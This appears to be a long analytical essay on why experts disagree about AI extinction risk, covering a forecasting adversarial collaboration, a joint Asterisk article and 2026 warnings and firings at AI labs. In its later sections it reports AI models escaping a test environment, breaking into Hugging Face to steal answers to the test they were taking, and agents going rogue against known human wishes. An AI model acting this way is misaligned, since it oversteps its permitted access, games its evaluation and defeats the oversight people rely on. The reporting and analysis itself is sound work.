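The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant human extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion.

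| | Skeptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 AI safety researchers and other specialists |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The worried group's estimates moved further than the skeptics' did, but mostly not because of the skeptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the discussion, a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arose. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

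### The search for a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 short questions about events by 2030 and four longer questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each short question and about an hour on each longer one. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. From these estimates, the researchers calculated how likely each participant must think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

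A useful crux has to be reasonably likely as well as alarming or reassuring. The best crux for bringing the two groups' views closer together was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

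| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (worried) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Risk if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are 22.7 percentage points apart. To predict how far apart they will be in 2030, the researchers needed one probability that testers would find the abilities, and took it from the geometric mean of the two people's odds:

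combined odds = √(0.15/0.85 × 0.315/0.685) = 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%

gap if testers find the abilities = 30.5 − 0.2 = 30.3 points

gap if they don't = 19.4 − 0.2 = 19.2 points

expected gap = 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

The answer should therefore narrow the gap by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives small probabilities more weight, and put the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.2 points. The gap narrows only if testers don't find the abilities. If they do, Blake hardly reacts, Yael becomes more worried, and they end up further apart.

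Blake reacts unusually little. The median skeptic would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, but gave the discovery only a 1% chance of happening. Very confident people can't expect to find a strong crux, because their current estimate has to equal the average of their possible future estimates. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance (0.1 ÷ 1) of later putting it at 1% or more.

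Some answers were also unstable. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. In the ten-minute version, the median worried participant said such disasters would raise the risk of an existential catastrophe to 37%. In the one-hour version, the median answer was 17%, which was below the group's starting estimate and meant that the disasters now implied a lower risk. Participants may not know in advance how they would react to such events. Several worried participants had not expected new policies to change their minds much, but they lowered their estimates that spring because policymakers were paying attention.

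### Which explanations survived

The experiment provides fairly good evidence against the idea that the two sides disagree because they haven't talked enough. Both sides spent weeks on the subject, and in a final survey each could list the other's main arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched.

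A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed an important gap in those lists. The skeptics' summary of the worried position left out the worried group's first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics' own first argument was that many things have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct.

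An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. Suppose there are four independent steps, each with a 20% chance of going badly.

extinction requires all four to go badly: 0.2⁴ = 0.16%

survival requires all four to go well: 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% chance of extinction

Two people who agree about every step can therefore reach conclusions as far apart as the two groups' were. A worried participant called the two approaches "default-success" and "default-failure".

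Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement, with no single question about events by 2030 accounting for more than about 5% to 10% of it. The researchers didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once, so a combination of events might explain more. Learning the answers to some popular questions, such as whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year or whether the government would require safety testing, would not have changed the median estimate in either group.

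The groups disagreed much more about the long term. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the worried group). But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. The skeptics thought that many important tasks would still require people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

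The researchers also asked about a wider set of harms, including AI halving the population or making human life miserable. The table shows each group's median estimate of the probability that at least one of these harms would happen.

| Period | Skeptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

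Over a thousand years, the two groups were almost equally pessimistic. Some skeptics took the subject seriously despite their group's figure of 0.12%. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another identified as concerned about AI and put the other camp's label, "risk-concerned", in scare quotes.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that many of the disagreements went beyond AI. Skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly and long theoretical arguments about the future usually fail. Worried participants thought history is a poor guide to something so new, and that less intelligent species have often fared badly when a more intelligent one arrived. A forum reader suspected a double standard, since people who trust long arguments about AI might not trust them on other subjects. Another replied that the worried side has to rely on theory because it is predicting a break with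 the past.

The two groups also trusted different people. Of the questions about events by 2030, the most informative for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5% or more. If that happened, the skeptics' median estimate would rise to 1%. The most informative question for the worried group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the worried group's median estimate would fall to 6%, while the skeptics' median would not change. An expert who speaks up may therefore persuade only listeners who already trust that kind of expert.

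### Skeptics with little to lose

The project is seriously limited as evidence about silent experts because the skeptics were mainly superforecasters, not machine learning researchers. The two domain experts among them may not have worked on AI either, since the experts in the 2022 tournament included graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks as well as well-published AI researchers.

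Spending 80 hours on human extinction is normal work for a superforecaster, but a professor of computer vision would have to explain it to colleagues. The skeptics in the study had also already taken part in a long tournament on the subject, and the researchers chose them partly because they were pleasant to work with. Nobody offered the same terms to a group of reluctant machine learning researchers, so the study doesn't show whether pay would persuade them to join the debate.

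For skeptics who were willing to take part, pay and a schedule seem to have removed the motivation gap. On titotal's theory of that gap, people who fear extinction should work much harder at the argument than people who don't, but the skeptics worked more than twice as long as the concerned participants. Their median was 80 hours, exactly the maximum the institute would pay for (ten hours a week for eight weeks). Some of the difference comes from the skeptics' extra reading and question sessions, and some from temperament, since they were also better at meeting deadlines.

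The exchange was also far more civil than most of the public quarrels. Seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied with the worried group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the worried participants were satisfied with the skeptics, and three were not.

Scholars in other fields describe similar benefits. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a study of researchers who had finished such projects, found that they usually understood the problem better afterward, though the projects rarely produced a winner. The study left out anyone who gave up halfway, so it probably makes the method look better than it is.

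### How the skeptics' forecasts have fared

One forum reader thought it was important evidence that the skeptics had held to their views. If a complicated argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, the reader wrote, it is probably not good enough to overcome the usual doubts about complicated arguments. This is reasonable if skill at short-term political forecasting carries over to AI.

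So far, the superforecasters' record on AI is poor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030, both much too late.

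The skeptics in the 2023 project expected more of AI than the worried group did on at least one question about 2030. Asked whether AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems, the median skeptic gave a 20% chance and the median worried participant gave 10%.

Neither group thought the answer would matter much to the main dispute. The median skeptic said such a success would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%. The median worried participant said 20%, slightly less than their estimate if AI solved none of the problems.

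The skeptics also gave AI a 19% chance of outperforming a team of ten superforecasters by 2030, while the worried group gave it 33%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the best AI on the forecasting site Metaculus was approaching the combined forecast of the site's users but was still far behind its professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) also found the professionals ahead of individual AI systems. It casts doubt on papers claiming that AI had caught up, because many of them tested AI on events that had already happened.

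The institute now tracks opinion through a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it started in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, so it reaches some of the people missing from the 2023 project. Taking part requires much less work than that project did. Members don't have to answer an opponent, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

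In spring 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than its experts on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as affordable AI that beats nearly all professionals at non-physical work. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Superforecasters had also raised their forecast of how important AI will be by 2040. It rose 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale in nine months, about twice as much as the experts' forecast.

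These forecasts may already be too cautious. Experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, while superforecasters expected this by 2028. At the same success rate, the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4-hour tasks, and the superforecasters' was 3.5-hour tasks. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

Outsiders have also challenged how the institute presents its results. Readers including titotal pointed out an error in the panel's first report involving a question that asked panelists to predict other people's judgments. The institute revised the report, according to a reader's update under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute called superforecasters "bullish" about AI overtaking them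 when its full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment runs the superforecaster pool, so it has an interest in that question.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI make their record a weaker reason to trust them, but they don't show that the 0.12% estimate was wrong. The skeptics already expected very capable AI this century. They doubted that it would want to kill everyone or be able to, and faster progress on software tasks doesn't resolve either doubt.

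### A joint article in Asterisk

In November 2025 the magazine Asterisk published a much cheaper kind of collaboration. Its authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had written "AI 2027", and their opponents, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had written *AI as Normal Technology*. Both works came out in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argues that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because companies and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology.

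The machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together. He, Kapoor and Larsen had attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future. "We were all quite surprised when the effort failed," the authors recall in the Asterisk article *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Carlini drafted the article from conversations with the others, who revised it until it represented their views, and Clara Collier edited it.

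The authors list 11 points of agreement. The most important ones are about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agree that AI will be a normal technology that spreads gradually until strong AGI exists, but that things will not be normal at all if it arrives within the next decade. They expect AI to match or beat human experts on most existing tests within a few years, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

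They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical systems. They want developers to accept independent audits and protect whistleblowers, and governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry. They all think that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, and that AI rapidly improving itself in secret would be dangerous.

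The remaining differences are large. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, and think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. They also think other safeguards will fail once AI becomes superhuman, so solving alignment matters much more to them than to Narayanan and Kapoor.

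Both sides gained something that a hostile exchange probably would not have given them. "AI 2027," a famous story about superintelligence, won agreement from two prominent skeptics, Narayanan and Kapoor, that alignment is unsolved and that a secret intelligence explosion could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor got the other side to say in print that AI is a normal technology for now and that high test scores don't mean it can replace workers. One reader thanked both sides for "removing ammunition" from people who use expert disagreement as an excuse to do nothing.

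Unlike most of the skeptics in the 2023 project, Narayanan and Kapoor have professional standing in AI. The article doesn't mention payment, and they had other reasons to take part. They run a newsletter on the subject and are turning their essay into a book planned for 2027. Carlini did much of the tedious work, so nobody had to write an opening attack or answer hundreds of comments. That arrangement might suit a busy skeptic better than 80 hours of discussion, but it is hard to find a willing organizer with friends on both sides.

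The authors left the reasons for their long-term disagreement mostly unexplored. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, and that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. Under the article, a reader asked what evidence from the next two or three years would change each side's mind. A commenter on *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* reported a partial answer from Narayanan, who had said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That is a real test of his view, although people could disagree about what counts as "fairly general-purpose".

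The two sides may also have met when their forecasts were unusually close. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In the joint article, everyone agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the "AI 2027" side agreed "only barely".

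## The warnings of 2026 and the changed cost of speaking

In late 2025, it took a patient organizer to get the "AI 2027" writers and two prominent skeptics to say jointly that AI rapidly improving itself in secret would be dangerous. Less than a year later, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a related warning. By September 2026, some of their colleagues were publicly saying that AI might kill everyone.

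### From July to September

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026. Its signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The published list has 1,171 names, though *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a slightly higher count the next day.

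The signers included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Boaz Barak, who had written the "non-review" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also signed.

OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. They reached the internet through an unknown software flaw, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan reports that the incident seems to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the companies.

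In early September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in the post that drew more than 100 million views. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure of competition, rather than fake. Coxon also argued that private companies should not decide alone to build such systems.

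Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

On September 9, Paul Christiano, who had defended LeCun from misreadings three years earlier, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Together these figures imply a risk for the second and third years of:

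1 − (0.85 ÷ 0.96) = 11.5%

That is about 6% a year, so he expected the danger to grow. *Altman, Musk Back Amodei's AI Warning* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that within a week of Coxon's post, Amodei had called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had signaled support.

### How a joint statement protects its signers

Signing with many others makes it harder for an employer to single anyone out. Suppose employers would punish at most five people over a public statement, and choose them at random.

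10 signers: 5 ÷ 10 = 50% chance of punishment for each

1,171 signers: 5 ÷ 1,171 = 0.4%

Real employers don't choose whom to punish at random, so a signer whose colleagues mostly refused to sign is more exposed than you would expect from the total number of signatures. Senior signers help reduce that risk, because Anthropic could hardly punish a junior employee for signing the same text as its chief executive.

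The wording was also modest. The signers did not mention extinction or ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. A researcher who put the risk of extinction at 1% could sign as easily as one who put it at 50%, so the signatures don't show that 1,171 people fear extinction. The modest wording also made it easy for executives to sign. Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom the AI super PACs had fought over, accused tech companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory audits.

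John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this. An anonymous survey can show a researcher that many people in the field are worried, but a list of names can also show whether the researcher's own boss is among them. Such a list also makes it harder for newcomers to assume, as Krueger once did, that their colleagues have good reasons not to worry.

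Signers could add a comment in a personal capacity, and some were much blunter than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". But the site has only 76 comments, about one for every 15 signers. Many people may have had nothing to add, though the low number would also make sense if people feel safer signing a shared text than writing their own.

### Warning alone

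Coxon and Hubinger spoke for themselves, and people questioned their motives. Coxon could answer that his opinion had cost him shares in Anthropic. He left the company after four months, two months before the shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), giving up the Anthropic shares protected him from the charge of self-interest, but he had failed to say what should happen next.

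Hubinger kept his job, so he had no such answer. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took his post for a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Worried researchers used to risk looking like cranks. Those at AI companies now also risk looking like salespeople, because warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful.

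That suspicion is unpleasant, but it threatens a career less than a reputation for foolishness does. The most sought-after researchers are also hard to replace. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for talent has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that company policies on posting to X are "largely freewheeling". After researchers publicly objected to a pro-AI political group, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped his plan to give it a further $25 million. An ordinary engineer at the same company has much less bargaining power.

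### What the companies still control

Research papers face stricter checks than posts on X. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer in 2025 that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. The review "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", he said, because nobody wants to spend months on work the company may not release. Outsiders can't know how many papers researchers never started for this reason. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

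Some restrictions on speech still apply after people leave a company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 former employees may have signed agreements not to criticize the company. At the time, only five had publicly reported being released from them. Its list included Christiano. When readers of his 2026 statement asked, he confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had never addressed it publicly, and said that he held no OpenAI shares.

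Other readers discussed whether Christiano's new position had softened his tone. One thought it had, but still found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. Another resigned from a discussion group Christiano belonged to, saying that joining OpenAI's board committed him to not speaking plainly about AI companies. People who share his worry were criticizing him for being too close to a company.

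The companies have made some moves in the other direction. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI updated how it handles employees' complaints after Anthropic took similar steps.

On October 1, OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had been posting about AI safety for weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Korbak had written on September 11 that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he could say so.

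OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information", partly in work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models. The three deny this, and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Koch and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers, gives their side. Wang said she had opened an executive's e-mail by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

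OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers' opinions probably weren't the whole reason for the firings, since Korbak had criticized the company publicly for weeks before it acted. But the distinction between opinions and information is little comfort to employees who want to warn people, because a convincing warning usually depends on what they have seen at work. Whatever the reason for the firings, colleagues will remember them when deciding whether to talk to an outside evaluator.

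### Five professors answer their university

Professors don't need an AI company's permission to comment. The University of Washington's news office asked five of the university's researchers how alarming they found the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents, and UW News' *Q&A* (2026) published their reactions on September 16. Most of what they said about extinction was indirect.

- Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist, found the hacks somewhat alarming, but "not due to the hypothetical risks from an anthropomorphized runaway AI". She blamed companies for running complex, interconnected systems without standard safeguards, and thought people were sensationalizing the results as AI risk.
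- Ryan Calo, a law professor, was "a little skeptical" of the timing and wondered whether OpenAI wanted its systems to seem as scary as Anthropic's. He still found the behavior concerning. In a separate opinion piece for the magazine Undark, Calo called annihilation a "speculative, dystopic risk" that distracts from AI's present harms.
- Noah Smith, a computer scientist and the university's vice provost for AI, said the public had heard that "the beast got out of the cage" but knew too little about the cage. The incidents might show an important new ability without showing the larger danger that people inferred from them.
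- Chirag Shah, an information scientist, half agreed with Timnit Gebru that companies use the scare to distract people from real problems. He also agreed with Geoffrey Hinton about security threats, which he thought could be more devastating than AI's other harms. He warned that "we may not have time or opportunity to react, fix or reverse".
- Aylin Caliskan, also an information scientist, said that anyone who connects such a complex system to others should expect unforeseen exploits "by default". Her explanation doesn't require a machine with hostile aims.

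Like a commission, the invitation gave the professors a reason to speak, and each shared the page with four colleagues, so nobody had to speak alone. The format protected skeptics more than anyone else. According to the introduction, many experts consider "Terminator-esque claims" a distraction, so a professor who did fear extinction would have had to say so below a reminder that colleagues might find the fear silly.

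The university chose the five participants, all of them professors and one also a senior administrator. Their answers show that the old suspicion of extinction talk was still respectable at a large research university a week after Coxon's post. They don't show what a doctoral student would have felt free to say.

### A mathematician's objection

In October Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who studies black holes and differential equations rather than machine learning, made a much longer case for doubt without an institution's invitation. Klainerman (2026) argued in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that AI's achievements, though impressive, don't show that it can invent new theories or improve itself without human direction.

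He accepted that some AI systems now rewrite parts of their own code and test the results, but people designed the goals and the experiments. He compared this to attempts to create life in a laboratory. Chemists have made many of the components of a living cell, but after 70 years nobody has got them to sustain one another. He expected a self-sustaining "intelligence explosion" to be harder still, and asked what measurable objective could lead a machine to discover calculus or general relativity.

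The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI doesn't have to sustain itself unaided to become dangerous. Companies supply the electricity, chips and money. Christiano's argument requires only that automated researchers improve the next generation of automated researchers. He thought this could produce more progress in algorithms in six months than the previous near-decade had. Klainerman is right that nobody has demonstrated such acceleration, but that doesn't show the danger is very unlikely, and he offered little argument for that stronger claim.

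Klainerman's reasons for writing were mostly professional. OpenAI had announced an AI-generated solution to a famous problem about fluids on the day Coxon resigned, and followed it in October with hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, had predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Klainerman thought such predictions demoralized young mathematicians, and called them "as irresponsible as predictions that AGI will soon kill us all". His objection fits titotal's theory that skeptics write when they think the other side is doing harm. He also wanted universities and funders to create a consortium that would give researchers powerful AI without exposing their unpublished ideas.

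Klainerman predicted that the alarm would grow into an "intensely vocal and moralizing" movement, but he didn't describe any penalty for opposing it. He had already published two articles on the subject that year. The only threat to a career in his essay is unrelated to extinction. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had told an OpenAI researcher that he would go public about how the company was releasing a result. According to Buckmaster, the researcher asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" This is one side's account of a private conversation, but if it is accurate, criticizing a powerful company can be risky whatever a researcher thinks about extinction.

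### Whether doubt is now the costly opinion

Many skeptics spoke under their own names after September, which suggests that doubt had not become as embarrassing as worry once was. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, debated Max Tegmark in a video for the New York Post and then wrote about it in *Etzioni on AI* (2026). In CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"*, a Carnegie Mellon professor who specializes in AI security called the dire warnings misplaced. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the linguist Emily Bender said in KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) that regulators should pay attention to "the real harms", such as harms to workers, education and health care. LeCun had been just as dismissive in May.

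Skeptics of a pause also have powerful allies, so an academic who finds the alarm exaggerated is hardly isolated, though they may dislike those allies. On the day Coxon resigned, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country could not pause because China wouldn't.

These examples, like LeCun's, involve established people, so they can't show whether junior researchers are keeping their doubts private. The case for a reversal is strongest inside the AI companies, which few outsiders can observe. An Anthropic employee who thinks extinction is a fantasy now disagrees with the chief executive, the head of alignment science and many colleagues. In some teams that could be as awkward as worrying about AI was in a computer science department in 2012. None of the skeptics above works in such a team, and no current employee seems to have publicly described the experience.

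The stigma may have reversed in particular workplaces, but a general reversal looks unlikely so far. Worried employees still face the better-documented dangers. They depend on companies that can block a paper from being published, and OpenAI has fired three of them for reasons they dispute.

### Fewer skeptics or quieter ones

In the invented field of 1,000 experts, 700 were skeptics and 1% of them spoke, so the public heard 7 skeptical voices. Even if that number fell to 4, stigma would be only one possible cause.

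skeptics keep their opinion but speak less: 700 × 0.57% = 4

some skeptics change their minds: 400 × 1% = 4

The public would hear the same thing in both cases. The difference matters because only the first would mean that the debate had lost opinions people still hold.

The events of 2026 gave skeptics good reasons to reconsider. More than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents went rogue over several months, according to NPR's *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (2026), and records of the Hugging Face attack show that agents carried it out even though they understood people didn't want them to. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the old assurance that AI will remain a tool unless somebody programs it to seek control. It fits Roesner's complaint about missing safeguards much better, though neither interpretation establishes how likely extinction is.

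Christiano gives the clearest account of becoming more worried, and he attributes the change to AI's rapid progress and the continued difficulty of alignment. He also cites the recent incidents as public evidence that the danger is more than theoretical. But he was never a skeptic like LeCun, and he wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He was a moderate who became more worried, so his case is weaker evidence about people who used to dismiss the whole subject. The November survey in which most AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development also suggests that opinions moved, although a person can want slower progress without expecting extinction.

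Many skeptics seem to have narrowed their claim instead of abandoning it. The Carnegie Mellon professor thought the risk of AI going rogue was real, and Etzioni agreed with Tegmark that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, argued in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people* that the immediate problem was one unstable kind of product, agents that work unsupervised for long periods with dangerous tools. He argued that companies could stop racing to make these agents more powerful. People who had merely become afraid to dissent would more likely say nothing than give detailed reasons for a smaller disagreement.

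The experiment comparing named and anonymous answers could separate the two explanations, and AI companies would be the best place to run it. When worry made a researcher look like a crank, people should have given lower risk estimates under their own names than anonymously. If doubt is now the embarrassing opinion, the named estimates should be higher than the anonymous ones. If people have changed their minds, both should have risen together.
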